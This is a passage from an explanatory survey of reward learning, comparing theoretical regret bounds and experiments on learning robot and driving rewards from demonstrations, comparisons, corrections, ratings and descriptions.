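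If the person demonstrates in every round, they no longer need to notice the machine's mistakes. In the route example, the loss from a wrong choice is at most half the width of the interval, and each wrong choice halves the interval. The total loss is therefore at most 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10, however many trips there are, even if the machine never stops making mistakes.

Researchers took much longer to prove the same for many weights. They study the problem as online inverse linear optimisation, in which a learner recommends an option from a new menu each round and then sees which one an expert picks. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a junior doctor who learns from a senior doctor's choice of treatment for each patient. An option can also be a whole policy, described by its feature counts, if the learner knows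 the dynamics.

The earliest method had a cumulative regret of order √T. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, reached order d log T with an algorithm whose work per round does not grow with T. In September 2026, Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, removed T altogether and reached order √d, but had no practical limit on the computing time. A month later, Gupta and colleagues found an efficient algorithm with

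cumulative regret < 13√d for every T

when the weight vector and the options all have length at most 1. With 100 weights, the total loss stays below 130 however long the machine works. No learner can do better than order √d, since an adversary can ask about each weight once, before the learner knows anything about it.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

All these results assume that the person always demonstrates the best behaviour. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with the same assumption and then drops it. In each round, the learner answers a question that may have many correct answers, then sees one answer from a demonstrator. It gets no feedback on whether its own answer was right. Its only prior information is that the true reward function is one of N candidates.

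The learner starts by giving each of the N candidates a weight of 1, and it picks the answer that candidates with the most total weight mark as correct. If the demonstrator is always correct, the learner then drops every candidate that marks the demonstrated answer as wrong. Among the rest, it doubles the weight of every candidate that marks the learner's answer as wrong. The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so dropping candidates removes at least as much weight as doubling adds. The true candidate is never dropped, and its weight doubles with each mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the initial total of N, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or ten with 1,024 candidates.

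This idea also narrows the gap that the 2017 results left. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) extends it to continuous rewards by checking candidates at several levels of precision. For d bounded weights, the number of rounds with a loss above ε is at most of order d log(1/ε), which matches the lower bound for repeated IRL. However, the computation is heavy because the number of tests in each round grows exponentially with d.

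If the demonstrator can make mistakes, dropping candidates is dangerous, since one bad demonstration could eliminate the true reward. Joshi and colleagues therefore adjust the weights by smaller factors, controlled by a step size η between 0 and 1. Write J* for the highest total reward possible over T rounds, J(person) for the demonstrator's total and J(machine) for the learner's, with rewards between 0 and 1 per round. Then

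J* − J(machine) ≤ (1 + 2η) ( J* − J(person) ) + (log₂ N) / η

Let D = J* − J(person) be the demonstrator's own total loss. Subtracting D from both sides gives

J(person) − J(machine) ≤ 2ηD + (log₂ N) / η

The best choice of η makes the right-hand side 2√(2D log₂ N). Since D is at most T, this is at most of order √(T log N).

Suppose the demonstrator loses 0.05 per round over 10,000 rounds, so that D = 500, and there are 1,024 candidates. With η = 0.1, the machine finishes at most 200 behind the demonstrator, so it may finish as much as 700 behind the best possible behaviour. The square-root bound applies only to the gap between the machine and the demonstrator. The other 500 is the demonstrator's own loss, which grows in proportion to T.

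No learner can promise more if the demonstrator's mistakes can take any form. Sakaue and colleagues point out that a demonstrator who always chooses an option with no features at all reveals nothing about the weights. Stronger assumptions about the mistakes give better bounds:

- Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, allow the demonstrator to be wrong in up to C rounds. For certain structured menus, such as choosing a fixed number of items from a list, regret is of order (C + 1) d log d and does not depend on T.
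- Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, bounds regret relative to the demonstrator by order √d + d^(1/4) √D. The learner does not need to know D in advance.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) proves that the square root of T can also disappear from the regret bound if the learner gives two or more answers per round and is scored on the best of them. The bound is then essentially independent of T, even with arbitrary demonstrations.

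### What comparisons add to the bound

In the five rounds above, a comparison would have taught the machine as much as a demonstration, because there were only two roads and the person never made a mistake. The theory of learning from comparisons usually assumes that people make mistakes, and make more of them when the options are close in value.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a machine that learns in a single decision process. In each round it runs two policies, πₜ and πₜ′, and the person compares the resulting trajectories. The probability that the person prefers ξ to ξ′ is

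σ( w · ( Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′) ) ), where σ(x) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−x) )

This is the choice model from the first section with two options and the rationality parameter absorbed into w. The machine fits the weights to all the answers so far, then draws random weights near the fitted ones, with more variation where it has less evidence. It plans a new policy using the random weights and compares it with the previous round's. The randomness makes the machine try behaviour it would otherwise never learn about.

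Regret counts both policies, since the machine has to run both:

R(T) = ½ Σ ( 2V* − V(πₜ) − V(πₜ′) ), summed over t = 1, …, T

where V* is the value of the best policy under the true weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, this is at most a constant times

√( κ d³ T log(dT/δ)³ )

Here d is the number of weights, T is the number of rounds, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Learning from comparisons instead of numerical rewards adds the factor √κ, where κ measures how flat the curve σ can become. It is the largest value of 1/σ′(x), where σ′ is the slope of σ and x ranges over every possible difference in reward between two trajectories.

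| Largest difference in reward | Chance of picking the better trajectory | κ | √κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,028 | 148 |

When one trajectory is much better, the person almost always picks it. The answers then look the same whether the difference is 5 or 10, so the learner can infer little about its size. This makes the guarantee very weak for long tasks. If the weights and the features at each step have length at most 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, two trajectories can differ by up to 20 and √κ is about 22,000.

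Learning can be much faster in practice. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, using a program to answer the comparisons. The method did about as well as a standard algorithm that was given the true reward. A variant that selected informative comparisons did best and needed far fewer of them.

### Where the square root of T comes from

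The route example also shows why noisy comparisons lead to a square root. Suppose the rough road saves 3.1 minutes, so it is better by 0.1. A person with a rationality parameter of 1 prefers it only 52.5% of the time. It takes about 400 answers for the 2.5 percentage points above 50% to equal one standard error. For a small difference g, it takes about 4/g² answers.

If the machine takes the wrong road in the meantime, it loses g each time, or about 4/g in total. Smaller differences therefore lead to a larger total loss, until they become too small to detect in T rounds, at around g = 2/√T. The total loss there is 2√T. Over 10,000 rounds, the difference is 0.02 and the loss is 200.

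If the person made mistakes at a fixed rate, close decisions would be no harder to learn than obvious ones, and the square root could disappear. Sakaue proves this for a related problem, in which the machine guesses the value of an option and hears only whether the guess was too high or too low. If each answer is wrong with a fixed probability p below one half, the best achievable total error is of order √d / (1 − 2p)², however many rounds there are. The square root in the bound for trajectory comparisons therefore depends partly on how people err.

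### The assumptions side by side

| | Amin and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues | Schlaginhaufen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine observes | An objection if the loss exceeds ε, then a demonstration | A demonstration every round, but no verdict on its own answer | Which of two trajectories the person prefers |
| Who chooses the tasks | The learner or an adversary | An adversary | One fixed task; the learner chooses what to compare |
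| Dynamics | Known | One-step choices, or deterministic dynamics that may be unknown | Any, if a planner can find a near-optimal policy for any reward |
| Possible rewards | Linear in d features, plus a known task reward | N candidates | Linear in d features |
| How the person errs | Never | Never, or in any way with total loss D | At random, more often when trajectories are close |
| What the theorem bounds | Rounds with a loss above ε | Mistakes, or total loss relative to the demonstrator | Total loss relative to the best policy |
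| Order of the bound | d² log(d/ε) | log N mistakes, or √(D log N) | √(κd³T), times logarithms |

The bounds for suboptimal demonstrations and for comparisons both grow no faster than √T, but they measure different losses. A machine that learns from comparisons approaches the best policy even though the person often answers wrongly, because the analysis assumes that the pattern of errors is known. A machine that learns from arbitrary demonstrations is only guaranteed to approach the demonstrator's level, though it could also correct for mistakes if it had the same information about the demonstrator.

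The bounds also differ in what they guarantee about generalisation. The bounds for demonstrations hold when every round brings a new task, but the bound for comparisons covers a single environment, so a machine could meet it and still have high regret on another map.

Even where the bounds depend on T in the same way, their other factors can differ greatly. With ten weights (d = 10) and trajectories whose rewards differ by at most 5, κ is about 150. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the comparison bound on average regret per round falls below 1 only after κd³, or 150,000, rounds. If each weight can take ten values, log₂ N is about 33, and the bound for demonstrations falls below 1 after about 33 rounds. Rewards in the two settings are on different scales, however, and a demonstration usually takes more effort than a comparison. Both figures are also worst-case limits, so the gap between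 them may be due more to the proof methods than to a real difference in how fast the learners improve.

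## A highway simulator and a robot arm: demonstrations, then choices between trajectories

A robot can learn from both demonstrations and comparisons, which the theorems in the previous section treat as alternatives. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues combined them in a method called DemPref (*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, 2019). Ibarz and colleagues had combined the two for Atari games the year before, but their method needs more data than people can easily supply on a physical robot.

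Demonstrations carry more information than comparisons, as in the small grid world, but they may be inaccurate because people find it hard to steer a robot arm with many joints. People can usually answer a comparison correctly. DemPref therefore uses a demonstration to find the rough region where the true weights lie, then uses comparisons to search within it.

### A rough prior, then precise questions

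DemPref assumes a linear reward whose weight vector has length at most 1, and it starts by treating all such vectors as equally likely. After n demonstrations, its belief is

P( w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ ) ∝ exp( β w · ( Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξₙ) ) )

This formula simplifies the choice model in the first section by omitting the division by a sum over every trajectory the person could have shown, even though that sum depends on w. The belief is therefore highest for weights that point in the same direction as the demonstrated feature totals, even if other trajectories would score higher under those weights. Suppose a demonstrator stays far from an obstacle only because the obstacle is out of the way. This reveals little under the full model, since the alternative trajectories stay far from it too, but under the simplified model it counts as evidence that the person cares about the obstacle.

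In the second stage, the robot shows the person two trajectories at a time. It picks the pair ξ and ξ′ with the highest value of

min( E( 1 − P(ξ | w) ), E( 1 − P(ξ′ | w) ) )

Here P(ξ | w) is the probability that a person with weights w prefers ξ, and E averages over the current belief. Each term is the share of the belief that the robot would discard after one of the two answers. The robot therefore looks for the question that removes the most uncertainty about the reward in the worse case. If the person never makes a mistake, an ideal question discards half the belief, and ten leave about a thousandth of the original belief.

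*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, the longer version of the work, describes a flaw in this rule. If the two trajectories are identical, the person picks each with probability 0.5 whatever the weights. Both terms then equal 0.5, the highest value the formula can reach, although the answer gives no information about the weights. The longer version replaces the rule with information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when giving it. In tests with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a robot arm, participants found the new questions easier to answer.

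The longer version also argues that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration gives the same information whenever it arrives, but a robot that has already seen one can ask better questions. This is certain for a single question but could fail over several, because the robot picks each one without planning for the next. In simulations of four tasks, the weights were consistently but only slightly more accurate when the demonstration came first.

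### One demonstration in place of twenty questions

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref in a 2D highway simulator. The reward had four features: the car's distance from the centre of its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other vehicles. A program with access to the true weights generated the demonstrations and answered the questions.

The learner's weights were as accurate with one demonstration and 10 questions as with 30 questions and no demonstration. Without a demonstration, the learner needed 35 questions to match that combination in a lunar lander simulation and 20 with a simulated robot arm. One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 questions.

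The researchers measured accuracy by the alignment of the learned and true weights, not by regret, which can be high even when the weights are closely aligned. In the route example from the first section, a learner with an alignment of 0.99 did worse than chance on a new map. The simulations also had no learner that used demonstrations alone, so they show how much a demonstration adds to comparisons but not how learning from feedback compares with standard IRL.

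Three demonstrations were not always better than one. They helped with the lander, but in the highway task they helped only during the first ten questions. With the arm, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations, since the arm is harder to control. The simplified formula may also have contributed, because it makes three demonstrations pull the belief three times as hard towards their feature totals, which do not necessarily point in the same direction as the true weights.

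A variant of DemPref makes better use of a poor demonstration by including it in the questions. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the top-ranked of the three goes into the next question. In the highway task, ten of these rankings achieved what would otherwise have taken about 20 questions when the first demonstration was good, and far more than 25 when it was poor.

### The arm that did not reach for its goal

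Palan and colleagues then compared DemPref with standard IRL in a study of 15 people. Each participant taught a physical robot arm to reach a goal while keeping low over the table and avoiding a block. They steered the arm with a keyboard. They gave the IRL system five demonstrations, and gave DemPref one demonstration and answers to 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because both sets of feedback had brought a simulated learner about equally close to the true weights.

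The robot then learned a policy for each reward in simulation and carried it out in a layout different from the training one. Participants watched three attempts per system. They judged the DemPref robot better at the task (p = 0.0201) and would rather use DemPref for a similar task (p = 0.0201). They did not find it significantly easier to train a robot with DemPref (p = 0.297). Several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question, or about 11 minutes over 15 questions.

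Many participants struggled with the keyboard, so the researchers expected IRL to do worse, but they were surprised by how badly it did. In many cases the arm did not even try to reach the goal. In several of these, IRL had given too much weight to avoiding collisions. In one test layout, the block was closer to the robot than in training, and under the learned reward the penalty for going near the block exceeded the gain from reaching the goal.

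Here is how this can happen, using invented numbers. Suppose reaching the goal adds 10 to the reward, and passing the block subtracts c in the training layout but 3c in the new one, where the block is closer. The true c is 2, but the robot has learned 5. In training, it calculates a reward of 10 − 5 = 5 for reaching the goal, so it does so and has no regret. In the new layout, it calculates 10 − 15 = −5, so it stays where it is. The true reward for reaching the goal there is 10 − 6 = 4, so its regret is 4. The robot reaches for the goal in training if its learned c is below 10, but in the new layout only if it is below about 3.3. This is the layout-dependent ambiguity described in the section on fifty maps.

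If the IRL system used DemPref's simplified formula, the formula may have made the problem worse, because the block was further away during the demonstrations. Palan and colleagues did not test this explanation. DemPref's comparisons could correct such an error, since they depend only on the differences between two trajectories.

The study cannot show that comparisons are better than demonstrations, because DemPref used both and no group gave comparisons alone. DemPref also chose which comparisons to ask for, whereas the IRL system did not choose what the participants demonstrated. Participants needed the keyboard to give demonstrations but not comparisons, so IRL might have done better if they had guided the arm by hand. The researchers expect that more varied training layouts and better features would have helped IRL. They suggest that comparisons may depend less on these, but leave the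 question to future work.

### Six lessons of each kind

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, measured regret and held the number of lessons constant. Their robot learns a neural network that assigns a reward to each state, so it does not need a list of features. Every lesson becomes a set of comparisons:

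- For a demonstration, the robot generates smooth random distortions of the demonstrated path and trains the network to score the original higher.
- For a correction, the person pushes the arm through part of its path. The network learns to score the new part above both the robot's version and distortions of the new part.
- For a comparison, the network learns to score the person's choice higher.

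In the first experiment, simulated people taught a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee either close to a table or without passing over a laptop. Each task had 15 simulated teachers. Every learner received six lessons, but the mix varied. Some received six demonstrations, others three demonstrations and three corrections, and others two lessons of each type.

Two lessons each of demonstrations, corrections and comparisons gave lower regret than any other split (p < 0.05). Corrections alone and corrections with demonstrations had the next lowest regret. Regret was higher for demonstrations alone, comparisons alone, and comparisons combined with either demonstrations or corrections. DemPref's mixture of demonstrations and comparisons therefore did worse than demonstrations with corrections.

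Mehta and Losey attribute the strength of corrections to their timing. Each correction responded to the robot's latest attempt, while all the demonstrations came before the robot had learned anything. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the type of feedback from the effect of its timing. The demonstrations-only learner also differs from standard IRL because it compares each demonstration only with nearby paths and ignores the many distant paths that are worse.

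The second experiment involved 15 real people, divided between three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping the arm away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Because the researchers had assigned the tasks, they could write down the true reward and calculate regret. Each participant taught the robot by four methods, with six lessons per method. The combined method had lower regret than adversarial IRL, a form of standard IRL, on all three tasks (p < 0.05). Its advantage over behaviour cloning was statistically significant only for keeping the arm away from the person. Participants thought the combined method had learned the task better than the others, but did not find giving feedback with it any easier.

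This is a rare measurement of regret with human teachers, but the methods differed in more than the type of feedback. Adversarial IRL improves by trial and error, and it had only six demonstrations to learn from. Participants could also have given it corrections, but after two demonstrations its behaviour was so far off that they preferred to demonstrate the whole task again.

### When the robot lacks a feature

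DemPref works only if the robot already has a feature for everything the person cares about. Mehta and Losey tested what happens when features are missing. They simulated 500 people whose rewards depended on the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each simulated person gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons.

With all three features, DemPref had lower regret than the neural network. With one feature removed, its regret rose as it received more comparisons and ended higher than the network's. The network did better when it chose its own questions than when they were random, and worst when it had only the demonstration.

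More answers can do harm because the robot attributes every choice to the features it measures. Suppose a driver hates rough roads, but the car measures only travel time and tolls. If the smooth roads happen to be the toll roads, the driver keeps choosing them, and the car infers with growing certainty that the driver likes paying tolls. On a map where the toll roads are rough, the car will then pay to drive on roads the driver hates.

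One remedy is to let people teach the missing feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, call their method Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL). It works as follows:

1. When a person pushes the arm, the robot works out the most efficient push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. If the real push was much less efficient, the person was probably trying to change something else.
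2. The robot then asks for feature traces. In each trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "above the laptop", they start over the laptop and move away.
3. A neural network learns to give each state in a trace a higher value than the states after it. A trace of 31 states provides 465 such pairs.
4. The robot adds the new feature to its list and uses the original push to adjust the weights.

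Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep maximum-entropy IRL, which learns a neural network reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one feature: height above the table, distance from a laptop or distance from a person. Both learners had the other features. An expert gave either ten feature traces or ten demonstrations, and the demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces.

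To test generalisation, the researchers planned paths between 100 random pairs of starting points and goals, then scored the paths by the true reward. FERL's paths came closer than deep IRL's to the best possible reward (p = 0.0001). Its learned reward was also more accurate across 10,000 random arm positions, many of them far from the training data. FERL's accuracy improved with more traces, but deep IRL's did not improve consistently with more demonstrations.

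In a second set of tasks, the robot began with no features. FERL learned one, two or three features from traces, then set their weights by maximum-entropy IRL from one to three demonstrations. Deep IRL received 10 to 30 demonstrations. Both methods planned equally good paths when the reward had one simple feature, but FERL planned better ones when it had two or three. Because FERL also used demonstrations, its advantage came from teaching the features separately, not from replacing demonstrations with comparisons or corrections.

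FERL's advantage also depends on the teacher. Twelve people, most of them with technical backgrounds, taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. When only one feature was missing, FERL still learned a more accurate reward from their traces than deep IRL did from expert demonstrations on the real arm, but it had no reliable advantage when these participants taught all the features.

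Mehta and Losey later tested FERL against their own network and got different results. Each learner received one demonstration and 19 corrections from simulated people, and FERL also received ten traces for each missing feature. FERL matched or beat the network when the robot had all the features, but the network had lower regret on all three tasks when the robot had none. A network that learns directly from raw states may therefore do well if people can correct its mistakes, even though deep IRL did poorly from demonstrations alone. *Robometer* (2026) instead trains a general-purpose reward model partly on comparisons between real and synthetic trajectories, so a new task does not necessarily require new demonstrations.

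### Keeping the demonstrations in use

DemPref keeps the evidence from demonstrations when it learns from comparisons, because Bayes' rule multiplies the two sets of evidence together. But if a neural network is trained on demonstrations and then on comparisons, the second round of training can overwrite what it learned in the first.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) proposes LEOPARD, a method that trains on both demonstrations and choices between trajectories throughout. LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above everything the machine has done so far, and bad demonstrations below it. It also uses any ranking among the demonstrations themselves. It then applies the choice model from the first section to each trajectory that ranks above others, as though the person had chosen it over every trajectory ranked below it.

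The researchers tested LEOPARD on two simulated walking robots (HalfCheetah and Ant), a lunar lander, and a grid with a cliff. Programs provided all the feedback. The table shows the average true reward at the end of training over 16 runs. Learners that used both types of feedback received half as much of each. The deep IRL figures are from the best of four training settings.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Cliff | Lander | Ant |
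|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep IRL, demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| Deep IRL, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| LEOPARD, demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, both | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |

Deep IRL followed by comparisons did worse than deep IRL alone in every environment, and much worse in three of them. The combined method had only half as many demonstrations, but LEOPARD did far better with the same mixture of demonstrations and comparisons. Brown and colleagues suggest that the standard sequence may lose information that only the demonstrations contain.

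The results do not show that a mixture is better than demonstrations alone. LEOPARD's scores with both types of feedback were within two standard errors of its scores with demonstrations only. The table also cannot show whether a demonstration is more useful than a comparison, because the researchers set the amount of each separately, aiming for moderate performance. In the cliff task, they also excluded runs with extremely low rewards, which removed three of the 16 demonstration-only runs and none of the comparison-only runs.

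Adding bad demonstrations to good ones raised LEOPARD's score to 883 in the cliff task but lowered it to 754 with Ant and 2,870 with HalfCheetah. The study reports reward, not regret. It tested each learner in the environment where it had trained, so it does not measure generalisation to new layouts.

### How people drive and how they want a car to drive

People who struggle with a keyboard give poor demonstrations of how to move a robot arm. Skilled drivers can show how they drive, but they may not want a car to drive that way. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that people tend to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. Participants preferred the style they believed was theirs, but they drove more aggressively than they thought.

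In a survey of 352 people, most similarly wanted a car that drives like a less aggressive version of themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021). The survey relied on people's own descriptions of their driving, which the earlier study suggests are unreliable. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* adds that people who trusted the technology expected the car to behave much as they do.

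If a person's driving differs consistently from the driving they want, more demonstrations do not help standard IRL. It learns the reward that explains how they drive, and a car that maximises this reward can still have high regret under the reward they have as a passenger. Demonstrations on new roads do not help either, because the person drives too aggressively there as well. The rationality parameter allows for random mistakes, but not for mistakes that always go in the same direction.

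Comparisons can help because the person judges the car's behaviour. In DemPref, however, the answers have to outweigh the belief that the demonstrations created. Suppose each demonstration multiplies the odds of an aggressive reward over a defensive one by 20. The person then compares an aggressive ride with a defensive one, and the model assigns an 88% probability to choosing the ride that matches the person's reward. Each choice of the defensive ride divides those odds by about 7.4. After one demonstration, two such choices make the defensive reward more likely than the aggressive one, but after ten demonstrations it takes 15. This is another reason to start with only one demonstration when people may not drive the way they want the car to.

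Mehta and Losey give a similar example for robot arms. A person who cannot reach across a table will always stop short when guiding the arm, but can still judge which of two complete movements is better. They propose that robots work out which types of feedback are biased and which are reliable, though their method does not do this.

Basu and colleagues also found that the preferred driving style depends on the situation. If the features do not capture how two situations differ, a single set of weights cannot describe what the person wants in both, and a car that has learned from comparisons in one may still drive badly in the other.

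## Highway, merging and roundabout tasks: six types of simulated feedback

Besides comparing two rides, a passenger could rate a stretch of driving from 1 to 10, show the car a better manoeuvre, or describe which situations are good and bad. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tests six types of feedback, all generated by a program, on the same ten simulated tasks. Six are locomotion tasks (making a simulated body walk, run or swim), one uses a robot arm, and three involve driving.

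The driving tasks come from a simulator called HighwayEnv. In the highway task, the agent earns reward for driving fast on a multilane road without colliding, and for keeping to the right. Metz and colleagues used a faster version with a less accurate simulation. In the merging task, according to a copy of the simulator's guide on Ecosyste.ms, the agent stays on the main road and makes room for cars joining from a ramp. HighwayEnv's *Environments* instead describes the agent as the one merging. In the third task, the agent must get through a roundabout while other cars enter and leave.

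### How the program generated feedback

For each task, Metz and colleagues trained five expert agents on the true reward and kept the best four. They recorded behaviour from 20 stages of the experts' training, so the data ranged from clumsy to skilled, and cut the recordings into 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps. A neural network then learned a reward function from one type of feedback at a time.

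| Feedback | What the program does | What the network learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Divides the range of returns into ten equal bands and scores each segment from 1 to 10 | Predict the score |
| Comparison | Picks the segment with the higher return, leaving out near-ties | Score the chosen segment higher |
| Demonstration | Has the experts act from a saved state and keeps the best attempt | Score the attempt above random behaviour |
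| Correction | Pairs the same expert attempt with the original segment, if the expert did better | Score the expert's attempt above the original |
| Description | Groups similar state-action pairs into 10,000 clusters and averages the true reward in each | Predict the cluster's average reward |
| Descriptive preference | Picks the better of two random clusters | Score the better cluster higher |

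For ratings and descriptions, the network minimises the squared error

( v − Σ r̂(s, a) )²

where v is the number the program gave and r̂ is the predicted reward, summed over the steps of the segment. A description covers only one averaged state-action pair, so its sum has one term. For the other four types, the network minimises −log P, where P is the probability that the choice model from the first section gives to the preferred option, based on the predicted rewards. The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred segment 1 unit higher, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 unit lower.

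The researchers then trained a new agent on each learned reward and recorded how much true reward it earned. As a baseline, they trained policies by behaviour cloning on about 500,000 state-action pairs from the same demonstrations. The agents trained on learned rewards practised in the simulator, for 100,000 to 200,000 steps in the driving tasks, but the cloned policies did not. Any gap in performance therefore combines the benefit of learning a reward with the benefit of practice.

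The discount factor causes a problem specific to driving. Ratings and comparisons depend on discounted returns, and the driving experts used a discount factor of 0.8, compared with at least 0.98 in the locomotion tasks. At 0.8, the first ten steps of a segment carry 89% of the weight and those from the 20th onwards carry 1.4%, so a crash near the end of a long segment would hardly affect its rating. The network, however, adds up its predicted rewards without discounting, which gives every step equal weight.

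An equal number of feedback items also doesn't mean equal effort. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which tests simulated ratings against simulated comparisons, points out that a person has to watch two trajectories for each comparison but only one for each rating. Demonstrations and corrections would require a person to perform the task 10,000 times.

### Driving results and locomotion results

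Metz and colleagues publish the driving returns only as learning curves, without numerical values, and the only tasks they discuss individually are locomotion tasks. They report that some types of feedback matched the expert in three of the ten tasks, but don't name the three. Their table of expert scores also leaves out driving. The driving experiments therefore don't give a firm ranking of the six types. The reward networks' errors on new data also varied more in the driving and robot-arm tasks than in the locomotion tasks.

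Across the ten tasks, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, and other feedback types often matched or beat comparisons. Swimmer was one of the exceptions, since demonstrations did best there. In Swimmer and Ant, agents trained on learned rewards did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

Descriptions had a large advantage because they gave the network the average true reward for 10,000 small regions of the task, each covering about 50 state-action pairs. To provide such descriptions, a passenger would have to score thousands of slightly different traffic situations. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback is hard to collect.

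Spoken remarks are a more practical way to describe what matters. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines them with steering corrections in a driving simulator. A driver who steers away from traffic cones may also move closer to a puddle, so the correction alone doesn't show why the driver steered. If the driver adds "Stay far from the cones!", a language model identifies which features the remark is about and estimates how much their weights should change. The car uses Bayes' rule to combine this estimate with the correction, relying less on the remark when it is vague. In driving and robot-arm simulations, this reduced the error in the learned reward weights by over 70% compared with corrections alone, though regret may not fall by as much.

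In the locomotion tasks, Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the agent performed. In Ant, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but the agents fell well short of the expert. In Humanoid, agents came close to the expert even though the correlations were lower, especially with demonstrations.

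With less data, every type of feedback did worse in locomotion, but comparisons declined less than ratings and descriptions. The researchers had set the rating bands and clusters using the full dataset, so the smaller samples were not quite what a program with less data would have produced.

### Demonstrations compared with random driving

These experiments do not directly test standard IRL. Metz and colleagues define a demonstration as standard IRL does, as behaviour at least as good as every alternative, but they trained the network only to score demonstrations above random behaviour.

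A reward can pass this weaker test and still produce bad driving. Suppose the true reward for a short drive is the average speed in metres per second, minus 50 for a crash. The expert averages 30 and does not crash, for a reward of 30. A random driver averages 25 and crashes, for a reward of −25. Suppose the network has learned the correct crash penalty but gives speed a weight of −1 instead of +1. It gives the expert −30 and the random driver −75, so it ranks them correctly. An agent trained on this reward would drive as slowly as possible. If the minimum speed is 20, its true reward is 20 and its regret is 10.

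Standard IRL would reject the learned reward, because driving at 20 scores −20 and beats the demonstration. A correction could also expose the error. If a cautious agent drives at 22 and the expert then shows the same stretch at 30, the learned reward ranks the attempt at 22 above the expert's. Demonstrations and corrections came from the same expert attempts in this study, so they differed only in what the network compared those attempts with. Even so, Metz and colleagues found that comparing them with random behaviour worked better than comparing them with other imperfect attempts.

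*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, comes closer to a direct test. It applies the Bayesian IRL likelihood to demonstrations, so its learner performs standard IRL when given only demonstrations. The team tested it on three grid worlds and three control tasks, none involving driving. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

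| Task | Demonstrations given | Score | Comparisons given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 1 | 80 | 64 | 59 |
| Grid with a trap | 1 | 47 | 64 | 78 |
| Lunar lander | 32 | 116 | 256 | 48 |

Standard IRL did better in two of these tasks, and learning from comparisons did better in the other. With one demonstration, the learner became confident about rewards along the expert's path but unsure about much of the rest of the grid. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but sometimes led the learner to give a high reward to places that agents often pass through on the way to something better. The researchers chose how much of each type of feedback to give, so the scores do not show which type is more efficient.

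### Added noise

In their main experiments, Metz and colleagues assumed that the person never made a mistake. They then added random errors at several levels, but reported those results only for locomotion. For ratings and descriptions, they perturbed the numbers. For comparisons, they perturbed the returns and reversed the answer if that changed which segment had the higher return, so mistakes were more common between segments of similar quality.

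- Descriptions were the most robust. Noise seriously affected the agents trained on them in only one task, Swimmer.
- Ratings and comparisons were more sensitive. The rewards learned from them became much less like the true reward as noise increased.
- Corrections sometimes produced better agents with moderate noise than with none. The researchers suggest that noise made the network concentrate on pairs with a clear difference.
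- Demonstrations produced rewards that were less like the true one to begin with, and noise changed this relatively little.

The result for demonstrations probably depends on comparing them with random behaviour, since a somewhat worse demonstration is still far better than a random one. The researchers also added the noise to the recorded states and actions instead of having a worse driver perform the task, so their data doesn't show how a mistake such as braking late changes what happens next.

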